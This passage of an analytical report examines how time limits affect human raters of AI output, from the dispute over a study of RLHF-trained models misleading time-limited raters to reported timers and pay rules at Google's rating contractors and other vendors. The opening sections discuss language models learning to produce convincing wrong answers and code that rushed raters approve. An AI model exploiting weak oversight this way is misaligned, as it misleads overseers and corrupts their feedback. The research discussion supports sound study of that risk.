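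The size of the difference could still depend heavily on the time limit. The study had no group of raters with more time, so nobody knows how much of the difference would remain after a longer review. Cost may be one reason for this. With one judgement per program, allowing 20 minutes for each of the 500 programs would have taken 167 hours, more than the roughly 150 hours of rating in the whole study.

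As with the maths solutions that trainers judged in 45 seconds, RLHF could make errors harder to catch by making outputs slower to check or by lowering the best accuracy raters can reach. The table gives the share of errors an unbiased rater would miss in each case. The original model uses the earlier invented values (L = 2, b = 0.5 per minute, t0 = 1 minute). In the second column of percentages, the starting point t0 is three minutes. In the third, the ceiling L is lowered to 1 instead.

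| Minutes on the item | Original model | Trained model, slower to check | Trained model, lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| 5 | 19% | 26% | 33% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 31% |

After one minute, the models look equally misleading because raters are guessing about both. If the trained model's outputs only take longer to check, the gap between the models is 24 points at three minutes and almost disappears by ten. If the outputs also limit how accurate raters can get with unlimited time, the gap grows slightly, from 12 points at three minutes to 15 at ten. A short limit can therefore exaggerate the effect of RLHF or hide part of it, and readers can't tell which from results at a single limit.

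On the reading task, more time would probably close much of the gap. Anyone with half an hour can read the story and answer the question without relying on the model's argument. Untimed readers of QuALITY stories chose the accepted answer 91% of the time, even with four options. If raters did about as well, they would accept few wrong answers from either model, so a gap of 24 points would be unlikely. Even a few extra minutes would help them check the story for a quotation the model had invented.

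The effect of extra time on the program ratings is harder to predict. One of the trained model's wrong programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's unit tests, but it passed all four tests that a rater wrote, and the rater was certain it was correct. Four tests picked at random from the benchmark would all have passed only about once in 200 tries (0.268⁴ ≈ 0.005). The rater's tests must have been far easier than the benchmark's, and writing more like them would have helped little. Extra time would help if raters used it to try larger or stranger inputs, or to work through the code line by line. They might well have done so, because most of the additional wrong approvals after RLHF were at 75% confidence, which suggests that these raters still had doubts.

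### The dispute over how the models were trained

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the study but found problems in its training code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that these problems may explain much of the result. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often or how strongly ordinary RLHF has that effect.

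During training on the reading task, the code cut each story to about its first 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward models never received the story. An appendix to the original paper lists their inputs without the story but does not discuss the omission. In most cases, the model couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so the model could learn little except how to sound plausible. When the critics reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

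They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could handle the length, rewrote the reward model's instructions, and had the model reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from about 50% to 72%, the opposite of the original result.

The full stories were not the only reason for the reversal. Chandna and colleagues also ran a test with shortened stories and a reward model that wasn't given the story, while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference, but they did not test the two separately.

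They did not rerun the task-specific version or the programming experiment, and they did not repeat the human study for either task. In the code for the programming experiment, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that the model's programs could not exceed 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that is hard for raters to read. Still, they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programs.

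Wen and colleagues replied that they had set out to simulate flawed supervision, and that they had never prompted or rewarded the model to deceive people. They said that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real raters with limited time can't check a long text for every answer. The two easy tests in the programming task likewise represented raters with little time to write their own tests.

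The reply makes time pressure part of the training as well as the test. For programs, the simulation is fairly close, since raters in the pilot wrote about two simple tests each. For the reading task, it is much harsher than the conditions the raters faced. A reward model without access to the story is like a rater with no time to open it, but the human raters had three minutes to search it for evidence.

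The critique casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce such a misleading model, but it does not change the finding that raters with three minutes per answer accepted 70% of the wrong answers from the model trained with the general reward. Nobody appears to have repeated the human study since, with the same time limits or longer ones.

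## How long raters take when nobody limits them

How tight a three- or ten-minute limit is depends on how long raters would take without one. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) has unusually detailed timings for people working without a limit. The researchers wanted to know whether models trained to reason at length write better short stories. They chose seven undergraduates in English and psychology from 70 applicants and gave each the same 60 pairs of stories. For each pair, the raters made six choices: five on particular qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and one on overall preference.

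The raters had a week to finish and could spend as long as they liked on each pair. The median time for the 420 judgements was 5.2 minutes. The ten-minute "cap" the researchers mention applies only to their graphs, and some judgements took longer. An earlier paper with nearly the same title uses the same seven raters and timings, so the two papers count as one measurement.

The stories averaged about 530 words, so raters read about 1,070 words per pair. The slowest rater's median time was 418 seconds per pair and the fastest rater's was 108, nearly a fourfold difference on the same material. A five-minute limit would have cut short at least half of all judgements, but probably few of the fastest rater's.

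That rater's median time implies a reading speed of nearly 600 words a minute, even if the rater spent no time on the six choices. The 15 to 30 minutes that Bowman and colleagues allow for reading a 5,000-word QuALITY story implies 170 to 330 words a minute. The researchers kept the fast rater's data, pointing out that this person is an English major and a professional reader who kept a consistent pace. They also recalculated the results without each rater in turn. Leaving out the fast rater moved the reasoning models' share of the votes by 0.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the question, while leaving out some slower raters moved it by up to 4.1.

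Neither check shows that the fast rater read the stories properly. A habitual skimmer also keeps a steady pace, and the second check would probably have passed someone who answered at random, because the raters disagreed so much. Any two raters had the same overall preference only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The reasoning models won 55.2% of the overall votes, and removing one rater who had split evenly would raise that only to 56.1%.

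The rater's own choices are better evidence. According to the earlier paper, the rater preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 16 of 20 pairs in one part of the study, and random choices would produce a result that high less than 1% of the time. The rater was therefore responding to something in the stories, though it could have been something visible at a glance, such as GPT-5's shorter sentences.

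All seven raters kept a fairly stable pace across the 60 pairs. Four reported no fatigue. Of the three who reported fatigue, one thought it would have changed their answers and two answered "maybe". But the raters could spread about five hours of work over a week, so their steady pace is weak evidence of how they would work over a full shift.

The raters also had some reason to hurry, because each earned $100 however long the work took. The fast rater averaged 131 seconds per pair, which came to about $46 an hour. Someone who spent 418 seconds on every pair would have earned about $14 an hour.

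### From half a minute to more than an hour

Raters work at very different speeds on other tasks when nobody limits their time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators from Amazon's in-house team compared short chat replies and chose the more helpful or less harmful one, or "neutral". In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters compared long answers to deliberately difficult queries.

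In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues timed two ways of checking machine translations from English into German. In the established method, MQM, a rater marks each error in a paragraph, along with its type and severity. In ESA, the simpler method they proposed, the rater marks each error and its severity but not its type, and also scores the paragraph out of 100.

The slowest comparisons were for *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of how well AI models do real professional work. Experts in the relevant occupation read a work request and its reference files, ranked two or more finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and justified their rankings in detail.

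| Task | Time per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Check a translated paragraph, ESA | 29 seconds (median) | Kocmi and colleagues |
| Check a translated paragraph, MQM | 38 seconds (median) | Kocmi and colleagues |
| Compare two short chat replies | 47 to 48 seconds (median, adjusted for idle time) | He and colleagues |
| Compare two short stories on six questions | 5.2 minutes (median) | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* |
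| Compare two long answers to a hard query | 7 minutes (outliers removed) | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |
| Compare pieces of professional work | over an hour (mean) | *GDPval* |

The time per item can thus differ almost ninefold between two preference comparison tasks, even without counting professional work. Reading probably accounts for much of the difference. When the raters with the long answers also had to mark specific passages, their time rose only from 419 seconds to 455. The researchers suggest that the comparison alone was already demanding, since raters had to read the query and both answers carefully either way.

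Raters who set their own pace may still work too fast to find the errors. Kocmi and colleagues' MQM raters were professionals experienced with the method, yet they marked an average of 0.53 errors per paragraph. An earlier group of professionals using MQM on the same translations had marked 3.37. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the two groups. They had no timings for the earlier group, so it is unclear whether those raters were slower as well as stricter.

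Kocmi and colleagues also planted errors by replacing part of some translations with random words. Even without a time limit, MQM raters marked only 76% of these errors. ESA raters marked 56%, but they could also show their disapproval through the score, and usually did.

Raters who set their own pace may also stop reading early. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that 300 people recruited through Prolific had to uncover it with the mouse as they read. Each compared ten pairs of chat replies for a flat $3. They rarely skipped words at the start of a reply but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the reply they went on to reject. Skipping the end may be sensible when one reply is plainly worse, but it would work badly for judging correctness if the mistake was in the last paragraph.

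### What a time log records

Most of these times come from software logs, which include breaks as working time. Kocmi and colleagues' raters took breaks of several minutes to several hours so often that the logs were hard to interpret.

A few long breaks can account for most of the mean time per item. If raters spend 30 seconds on each item but one item in a hundred includes an hour's break, the mean is 66 seconds. The median stays at about 30 seconds, which is why researchers usually prefer it.

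In *CREMD* (2026), people labelled dogs' emotions in video clips averaging about 16 seconds. The median response time was 13 seconds for silent clips without context and 14 seconds for silent clips with context, but the means were 75 and 49 seconds. The researchers attribute the long times to breaks, yet they also take the lower mean with context as a sign that context helped people decide faster. The medians do not support that conclusion, since they rose slightly with context, perhaps because the clips without context were a little shorter.

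The median depends on how researchers calculate it. Kocmi and colleagues found medians of 38 seconds for MQM and 29 for ESA when they pooled all the paragraphs. When they took each rater's median and averaged those, the figures rose to 49 and 34. The second method weights every rater equally instead of every paragraph, which gives a few slow raters more influence.

Researchers can also clean the log, either by adjusting for idle time, as He and colleagues did, or by discarding times far from the median, as in the long-answer comparisons. Both methods can remove real work, because a rater who studies a difficult program for four minutes without touching the mouse looks idle, and an unusually long time may come from an unusually hard item. A hard cap would interrupt these same judgements, so a cleaned log can make a proposed limit look more generous than it is.

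Raters also get faster with practice. Kocmi and colleagues found that MQM raters became 0.20 seconds faster with each paragraph and ESA raters 0.17 seconds. They call this a small effect, but over a hundred paragraphs it would come to 17 to 20 seconds, which is large next to a median of 38 or 29 seconds. A time measured on a rater's first day may therefore overstate what the same person needs a month later. Experienced raters may speed up partly by checking less.

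### Slower raters and better ratings

One might try to predict the effect of a time limit from such logs by checking whether slower raters are more accurate. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, collected suitable data from 2,784 people online. Each person saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether the greenhouse gas emissions figure shown with each table was correct. An AI system had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those seven figures were wrong.

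Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (r below 0.04). Raters averaged 55 seconds per table, whether they judged it correctly or not. They averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. They may have sped up with practice, or the first three tables, which were the same for everyone, may have taken longer to read.

The results changed when Beck and colleagues compared raters while adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the version of the task. Slower raters were now more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, but they also "corrected" more figures that were already right. Beck and colleagues suggest that people who look for longer may start to see errors that aren't there, or that uncertain people both take longer and flag more figures to be safe.

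Slower raters may have been more accurate because they rejected more figures, rather than because they were better at telling right figures from wrong ones. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting an extra 10% of both the wrong and the right ones would raise accuracy by (4 × 10 − 3 × 10)/7, or about 1.4 percentage points. Rejecting more figures may also have made some raters slower, because half of them had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one.

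Several things that lengthen the log also affect accuracy, or hide its relation to time:

- Careful people take longer, but they would probably do better than careless people even under a cap. This makes time look more useful than it is.
- Hard items take longer and produce more mistakes, which makes time look useless or harmful. De Langis and colleagues found that pairs of raters who disagreed had read more slowly than pairs who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and had more often gone back and forth between the two replies. The extra time was probably a sign of a difficult choice. Returning to a passage was more common among raters who agreed, so how raters spend extra time may matter as well.
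- Idle time adds noise, which weakens any correlation. If breaks are unrelated to accuracy, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of the variation in logged time that comes from actual work. If that share is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.30 shows up as 0.15.

Even with a perfect log and equally hard items, the correlation could be misleading, because raters choose when to stop. Suppose two raters follow the speed-accuracy curve described earlier, with the same ceiling (L = 2) and starting point (t0 = 1 minute), but rater A approaches the ceiling faster (b = 1 per minute) than rater B (b = 0.25 per minute). If both stop when they feel equally sure, at a sensitivity of about 1.26, rater A takes two minutes and rater B takes five.

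| Invented example | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken without a limit | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Errors missed without a limit | 26% | 26% |
| Errors missed with a three-minute cap | 26% | 35% |
| Errors missed with a two-minute cap | 26% | 41% |

Without a limit, the slower rater is exactly as accurate as the faster one, so time and accuracy are unrelated in the log. If a manager concluded from this that raters could safely work faster and set a two-minute cap, rater B would miss 41% of errors instead of 26%.

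## Task timers for Google's contracted AI raters

The best-documented time limits in commercial rating are those for contractors who judge answers from Google's chatbots. Google buys this work from suppliers such as Appen, Accenture and Hitachi's subsidiary GlobalLogic, and some suppliers hire raters through staffing agencies. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports an estimate by Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU), that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 such workers across seven to ten contractors. Most of what is publicly known about the raters' timers comes from leaked documents, press interviews and union statements, which are better evidence that short timers existed than of how common they were.

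### Bard in 2023

In January 2023, some of the contractors who rated Google's search results began to receive chatbot answers to rate instead. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarises a report by Insider, describes a preference comparison in which raters saw a prompt and two answers and had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better one. Some said they had too little time to research the answers, especially on technical subjects, so they guessed. Such guesses are unlikely to be random, because a rater who can't check the facts can still judge which answer reads better.

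That July, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg story, described internal documents in which deadlines for auditing an answer could be as short as three minutes. Wen and colleagues later used the same cap for their reading task. Six current contractors told Alba that their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex as Google raced to catch up with OpenAI. Without specific expertise, they assessed answers on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* draws on the Bloomberg story, so it is not an independent source for these claims.

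Whether three minutes was too short depends on what Google wanted raters to check. For judgements of helpfulness, the guidelines required them to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, but did not require "a rigorous fact check". In one example, the guidelines classified the wrong year for the film *Moonwalker*, in an answer about Michael Jackson, as a minor error. A rater could probably check an answer to that standard in three minutes. Many factual errors would still get through, as much because of the instructions as because of the time limit.

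Other tasks were harder to fit into a few minutes. Raters often had to decide whether an answer contained verifiable evidence. One example in the instructions was about the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Someone without medical training might quickly find a standard dose, but would need longer to learn when it doesn't apply.

### The Appen letter

In May 2023, Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by Appen, warned the US Congress in a letter that the speed of reviewing could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. The letter was submitted to a Senate hearing on the oversight of AI.

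In September 2023, Stackhouse wrote in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* that the time allowed for a task seems random, and that raters often get two or three minutes for something that takes ten minutes to verify. An automated system can lock raters who take too long out of their accounts, leaving them without paid work until someone resolves the matter days or weeks later. Raters may release a task that allows too little time, but the system can also lock them out for releasing too many.

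If this description is right, the task stayed open when the time ran out, and the penalty came later. Raters could then overrun on one difficult answer and make up the time elsewhere, which a hard cap would prevent, but this was risky if they didn't know how many overruns would trigger a lockout.

Suppose a rater has three minutes for a task that takes ten minutes to check. Taking the full ten minutes or releasing the task adds to the risk of a lockout. Guessing after three minutes doesn't, though it may hurt the rater's quality score if someone spots a mistake. A rater who works 25 hours a week at Stackhouse's wage of $14.50 an hour would lose $362.50 in a week's lockout. Stackhouse says that most raters rate as accurately as they can in the time they have.

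Google disputed that an automated system flagged raters for exceeding time targets. It said Appen was responsible for all performance reviews, and Appen did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Appen could have run a system that flagged raters without Google's involvement. Alba reports that the contractors' only direct way to contact Google was a comments box on each task, so they had little way of knowing whose system it was.

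### The end of skipping

GlobalLogic joined Google's AI work in May 2023 with 25 "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate. By January 2025 it had about 1,800 raters. Raters could originally skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics, but in December 2024 Google reportedly told GlobalLogic to end this. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch, quotes the new guidance that raters should not skip prompts that need specialised knowledge, but should rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

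The old rule was about expertise rather than time, but raters who don't know a subject often need longer because they have to look more things up. In the earlier example, eight of the twelve answers need three minutes each and four need nine. With a five-minute timer, a rater who is allowed to skip can check the eight properly and leave the other four, perhaps for a specialist who needs less time. Without that option, the rater has to submit all twelve, including four after little more than half the time they need. One contractor objected to the new rule on similar grounds, saying that the point of skipping had been to give the task to someone better.

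A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were only rating what they understood, such as the formatting. This is reasonable if Google keeps partial ratings separate from full ones. If it uses only the score and ignores the note that the rating is partial, a wrong answer can score higher because it is well formatted.

In early 2025, GlobalLogic also barred its raters from its internal social channels during working hours, so they could no longer save time by asking a colleague. Fraizer reports that the company also forbade content moderators to ask each other too many questions, while expecting them to be 97% accurate.

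### Thirty, fifteen and five minutes

In September 2025, the Guardian reported that one GlobalLogic rater's timer had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. The task was to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more.

Reading takes the same time under either limit, so halving the limit cuts the time left for checking by more than half. Reading 500 words takes one and a half to three minutes at 170 to 330 words a minute, the range implied by Bowman and colleagues' estimate for QuALITY stories. This leaves at least 27 minutes for checking under the 30-minute limit and at least 12 under the 15-minute limit. If each factual claim takes three minutes to look up, the rater can check nine claims under the longer limit and four under the shorter one.

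Wired then reported that another project had five-minute timers, which one worker often missed, and that there were threats of removal. At the end of that month, the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released a report with similar accounts from GlobalLogic contractors. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on interviews and the cross-vendor worker survey mentioned earlier. One contractor, employed through the staffing firm Digitive, felt like "a factory worker for knowledge". The contractor fact-checked all day with five minutes per task, under "a strict handling time" that managers monitored closely.

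Another Digitive contractor for GlobalLogic called the average estimated time "the almighty driver", particularly after the layoffs. Managers often knew that an estimate was bad, this person said, but raters got no clarification until they were halfway through a task. Raters also didn't know how their times compared with others', and some burned out trying to stay ahead.

A Digitive worker also described a meeting with the man in charge of all the rating projects for Google, who told raters, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". The reason given was that they had not yet secured the project. If so, speed was part of the bid, and the time estimate partly reflected what a supplier thought would win the contract. Estimates could keep falling if clients base each new one on logged times, because raters who cut corners to meet one target would make a shorter one look feasible.

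| Time per task | Task | Kind of limit | What happened to raters who ran over | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds to several minutes (2023) | Choose the better of two chatbot answers | Set time, type unclear | Unclear | Raters interviewed by Insider, cited by Search Engine Land |
| As little as 3 minutes (2023) | Audit an answer | Deadline | Automated flags, according to workers; Google disputes this | Documents and six contractors, in Alba |
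| 2 or 3 minutes (2023) | Verify an answer, which takes 10 minutes | Target with a later penalty | Possible lockout for days or weeks | One Appen rater, Stackhouse |
| 30 minutes, later 15 (reported 2025) | Read, fact-check and rate about 500 words or more | Timer, type unclear | Unclear | One GlobalLogic rater, in the Guardian |
| 5 minutes (2025) | Tasks on another project | Timer, probably a target | Threats of removal | At least one worker, in Wired |
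| 5 minutes (2025) | Fact-check | Closely monitored handling time | A manager's threat to jobs, described separately | One contractor, and one describing the threat, in AWU-CWA and TechEquity |

The table draws on perhaps a dozen people's accounts, and some people may appear more than once. Stackhouse also spoke to Bloomberg and could be one of Alba's six contractors. Several sources belong to a union that was campaigning for better conditions, and the union's researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted workers with complaints. Journalists tend to report the most extreme figures, and "as short as three minutes" means that other tasks allowed more.

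The documents are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. The interviews support each other to some extent, since people at different suppliers, two years apart, described limits of a few minutes and penalties for exceeding them. Only one rater described the drop from 30 minutes to 15, so it is unclear whether GlobalLogic shortened the timers generally or moved that rater to simpler work.

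### Accuracy targets and a shortcut

A GlobalLogic rater in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters were also expected to reach 97% accuracy after almost no training, using written guidance that did not cover the range of answers they saw each day. A rater with five minutes per task could complete 96 tasks in eight hours, and a third wrong answer would put them below 97%.

How this target affects ratings depends on how GlobalLogic measures accuracy. If it checks answers against carefully researched ones, the target gives raters a reason to slow down as far as the timer allows. If it compares raters with each other, the safest answer is the one an equally rushed colleague would give, and raters aren't penalized for missing an error that most of the others also miss.

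Practice might have made the pace more manageable. Kocmi and colleagues' raters got faster as they worked through similar paragraphs, but raters whose tasks change every day have less chance to do so. One GlobalLogic rater had learned to evaluate a model's answers for factual accuracy, tone and relevance, and enjoyed the work. Then the tasks changed without warning, and the rater now does completely different ones each day.

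Andrew Lauzon, a super rater and union member, said in an interview with the media outlet More Perfect Union that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of doing their own research. He said the managers wanted as many data points as possible, and the message was "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes".

This could make the ratings worse in a way that timing logs would not show. If Gemini wrote the answer under review, it may well repeat its mistake when a rater asks it to confirm a fact. The rater then accepts the error with more confidence than if they had guessed. A web search can also mislead, but its errors are less likely to match the model's.

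A contractor at Cynet, another of GlobalLogic's staffing firms, recalled an answer claiming that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. The contractor knew this was false. A rater without that knowledge would have had to check the claim, because the rule on skipping no longer let raters pass on a question for lack of expertise.

### Google's replies

In response to these complaints, Google told Bloomberg in 2023 that it tested its AI products rigorously and did not rely on raters alone to improve them. It also said that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating something else, such as tone or presentation. The guidelines on helpfulness partly support this, but they also included an instruction to make sure that answers did not contain inaccurate or misleading information.

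Google also said that ratings do not directly affect its models' output. In 2024 it told Engadget that the ratings, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems are working. This would make them an evaluation tool rather than training data of the kind used in RLHF, and an error that a rater missed would not directly affect the model's training. However, Google had told Bloomberg that raters used a sliding scale to provide more precise feedback "to improve these models". Feedback can improve a model indirectly, for example by helping engineers choose between two versions, so the statements are compatible and don't rule out an influence on the model.

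Combining many ratings removes random mistakes, but it does not remove mistakes that most raters make for the same reason. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are wrong and raters with enough time catch 16 of them. If a shorter timer means that they catch only 12, the measured error rate falls from 16% to 12%, and the chatbot seems to have improved when only the checking has changed. More ratings would make the 12% figure more precise without making it more accurate. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore right answers that raters reject.)

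Google has maintained that its suppliers are responsible for working conditions. It said in 2023 that they determine pay, hours and the tasks they assign, and in 2025 it told The Nation that the GlobalLogic raters were employees of Hitachi. GlobalLogic declined to comment for that article. None of these replies includes a typical time per task, which would be the simplest way to show that the reported times are unusual.

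### Firings and labour cases

On 31 May 2023, shortly after the letter to Congress, Appen fired Stackhouse and five other raters, citing business conditions. Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) reports that the union filed charges against both Google and Appen as joint employers. Nine days later, Appen told the six that they would get their jobs back with back pay, according to the union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). The reinstatement came before the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such charges, could decide whether Google shared responsibility for the raters' conditions.

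In September 2023, Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey led colleagues in writing to Google and eight other companies about underpaid and overworked data workers (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies*, 2023).

A similar dispute followed at GlobalLogic. In January 2025, Ricardo Levario and other union members sent colleagues a survey on pay and conditions, and two weeks later the company restricted its social channels. It fired Levario in February, and his complaint to the labour board alleges retaliation for raising pay issues (Fortune, 2025). It later fired Michael Bailey, another super rater, who had shared a recording of a disciplinary meeting with union members. Bailey had drawn attention earlier when managers announced heavier workloads and he said it would be nice to have the laid-off colleagues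 back.

The board at first had too few members to act on these complaints. It has since regained a quorum, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (December 2026). But the complaints concern retaliation and the right to discuss working conditions, so a ruling for the raters would not in itself give them more time per task.

A ruling that Google jointly employs the raters could matter more for the timers, because Google would then have to bargain with them itself. In January 2025, the board ruled that Google was a joint employer of a different group of contractors, but a court nullified the decision that April. Without such a ruling, raters would probably have to bargain with each supplier separately, and Google could respond by moving the work elsewhere. Bargaining with a supplier can still limit surveillance. In 2024, Accenture contractors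 who work on Google Help, a separate group from the chatbot raters, won a contract that bans software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements.

### Automating the ratings

Within about two months in 2025, GlobalLogic also cut more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which draws on Wired's reporting. The article also includes a claim that the raters' work was training an automated system to replace them. A Digitive contractor on Google projects similarly told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that some of the AI tasks they rated were themselves about rating AI tasks.

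An automated rater is not under time pressure, but, like a reward model, it can learn the errors of hurried people from its training examples. Removing the timer at that stage would not correct the labels. Google would need people with enough time to recheck a sample of them.

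## Average estimated times and expiring tasks at other annotation vendors

Vendors outside Google's chatbot projects also put timers on their tasks, and some tie the timer to pay. Workers' accounts are again the main source, but several vendors confirm in their help pages that they use timers.

### How an estimate becomes pay

The vendor or its client sets the expected time for a task before a rater opens it. Handshake, a careers platform that also recruits people for AI training projects, bases its time caps on the average time similar tasks need. Workers click a button to start the timer, see the time spent next to the limit, and can pause for breaks. The timer stops when they submit the task, and a message then shows the total time, split into active and inactive time. Workers who reach the cap still have to submit the task. In *Project Participation*, Handshake says its payment system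 keeps its own record of the time and advises workers to keep one too. Pay therefore seems to follow the recorded time, presumably only up to the cap.

Handshake says the caps are for efficiency and fairness. But a cap set at the average is tight, because some tasks take longer than average. If five tasks need 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 minutes, the average is six minutes and two of the five need more. If raters then stop at six minutes, the logged times average 4.8 minutes. A vendor that recalculated the cap from that log would set it at 4.8 minutes, which is too short for three of the five tasks. To avoid this, the vendor would have to base its estimates on how long people take without a cap.

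Vendors differ in what they do when a rater exceeds the estimated time. One worker at Telus, which also supplies raters for Google products, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the software times each task and that pay stops at the estimate. The worker gave the example of checking whether a YouTube video breaks the rules, where the video might last three hours but the estimate is five minutes. If the worker takes ten minutes, Telus pays for five. At $14 an hour, a wage that two Telus raters reported, the worker would earn the equivalent of $7 an hour for that task. The worker introduced this explanation with "I think", so it may be a guess based on past payments.

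Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, reportedly cut pay instead of stopping it when tasks ran over time. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes a report based on 35 interviews with Outlier workers in Europe, published that October by the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works. Workers said they usually had around 20 minutes per task and that Outlier halved the pay of anyone who took longer. It is unclear whether this meant half pay for the whole task or only for the extra minutes. At $30 an hour, a 20-minute task pays $10. Working a 21st minute would reduce that by about $5 under the first rule and add 25 cents under the second.

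According to Kaya Tasks' *What is an expired task?*, each task has a countdown, and when it ends, the task goes to another annotator. The first annotator earns nothing and loses any labels they had drawn. Kaya Tasks says it sets the limit because clients use the platform partly for its speed, and because the limit discourages people from hoarding tasks. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes similar software at an unnamed AI training platform, where the work included matching images and reviewing AI output. Salomons had to rush, and objected that the software counted a few extra seconds as a failure even when the extra time improved the work.

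The table shows how these rules affect a rater's earnings on the earlier batch of twelve answers, of which eight need three minutes and four need nine. It assumes a five-minute estimate and a wage of $15 an hour, the median in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. It compares a rater who gives each answer the time it needs, up to any limit the rule sets, with one who guesses after five minutes on the four hard answers.

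| Pay rule | Hourly earnings, careful rater | Hourly earnings, rater who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes' pay for every task, however long it takes | $15.00 | $20.45 |
| Pay for the time worked, up to five minutes | $11.00 | $15.00 |
| Five minutes' pay, halved if the task runs over | $12.50 | $20.45 |
| Five minutes' pay, but the task expires unpaid at five minutes | $13.64 | $20.45 |

Guessing pays $4 to $8 an hour more than careful rating under every rule, even the first, which doesn't penalise overruns. Under the last rule, the careful rater can't submit answers to the hard items, so the client receives those answers only from people who are faster or willing to guess.

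Quality checks can offset some of this incentive. Another Telus worker said the company rates its workers every week using quality-control tasks, so a rater who guesses on one of them may get a lower rating. But if those tasks include only easy answers, and none that take nine minutes to judge, a rater who guesses only on hard answers will still pass.

A vendor can create the same incentive without a timer by paying per task. Mindrift pays a fixed rate for completed and approved tasks rather than for hours worked. The need for approval gives people a reason to be careful, but every extra minute lowers their hourly earnings. The pressure to work quickly is greatest at the lowest rates. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story by the news agency AFP, a Venezuelan worker in Colombia reports earning between 5 and 25 US cents per task on five platforms.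 To make $3 an hour, this worker would need to finish a 25-cent task every five minutes or a 5-cent task every minute.

### A survey of 160 data workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most commonly Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

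Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet average estimated times (about 110 people, if all 160 answered the question). More than half of them, or at least 35% of the whole sample, felt that the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity also found that more than 60% of workers escalated or skipped tasks at least once in a while because the estimates were too short, and that 33% did so frequently every week. They do not say whether these percentages are of all respondents or only of those with estimates. If they are of all respondents, at least 96 people had skipped or escalated a task for this reason, or 87% of those with estimates. That is possible, but it seems high when only "more than half" thought the estimates were often too short. More likely, the percentages are of the 110 with estimates, in which case about 41% of the whole sample skipped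 or escalated tasks for lack of time, and about 23% did so frequently. The report's figures are not always consistent. For example, it gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another.

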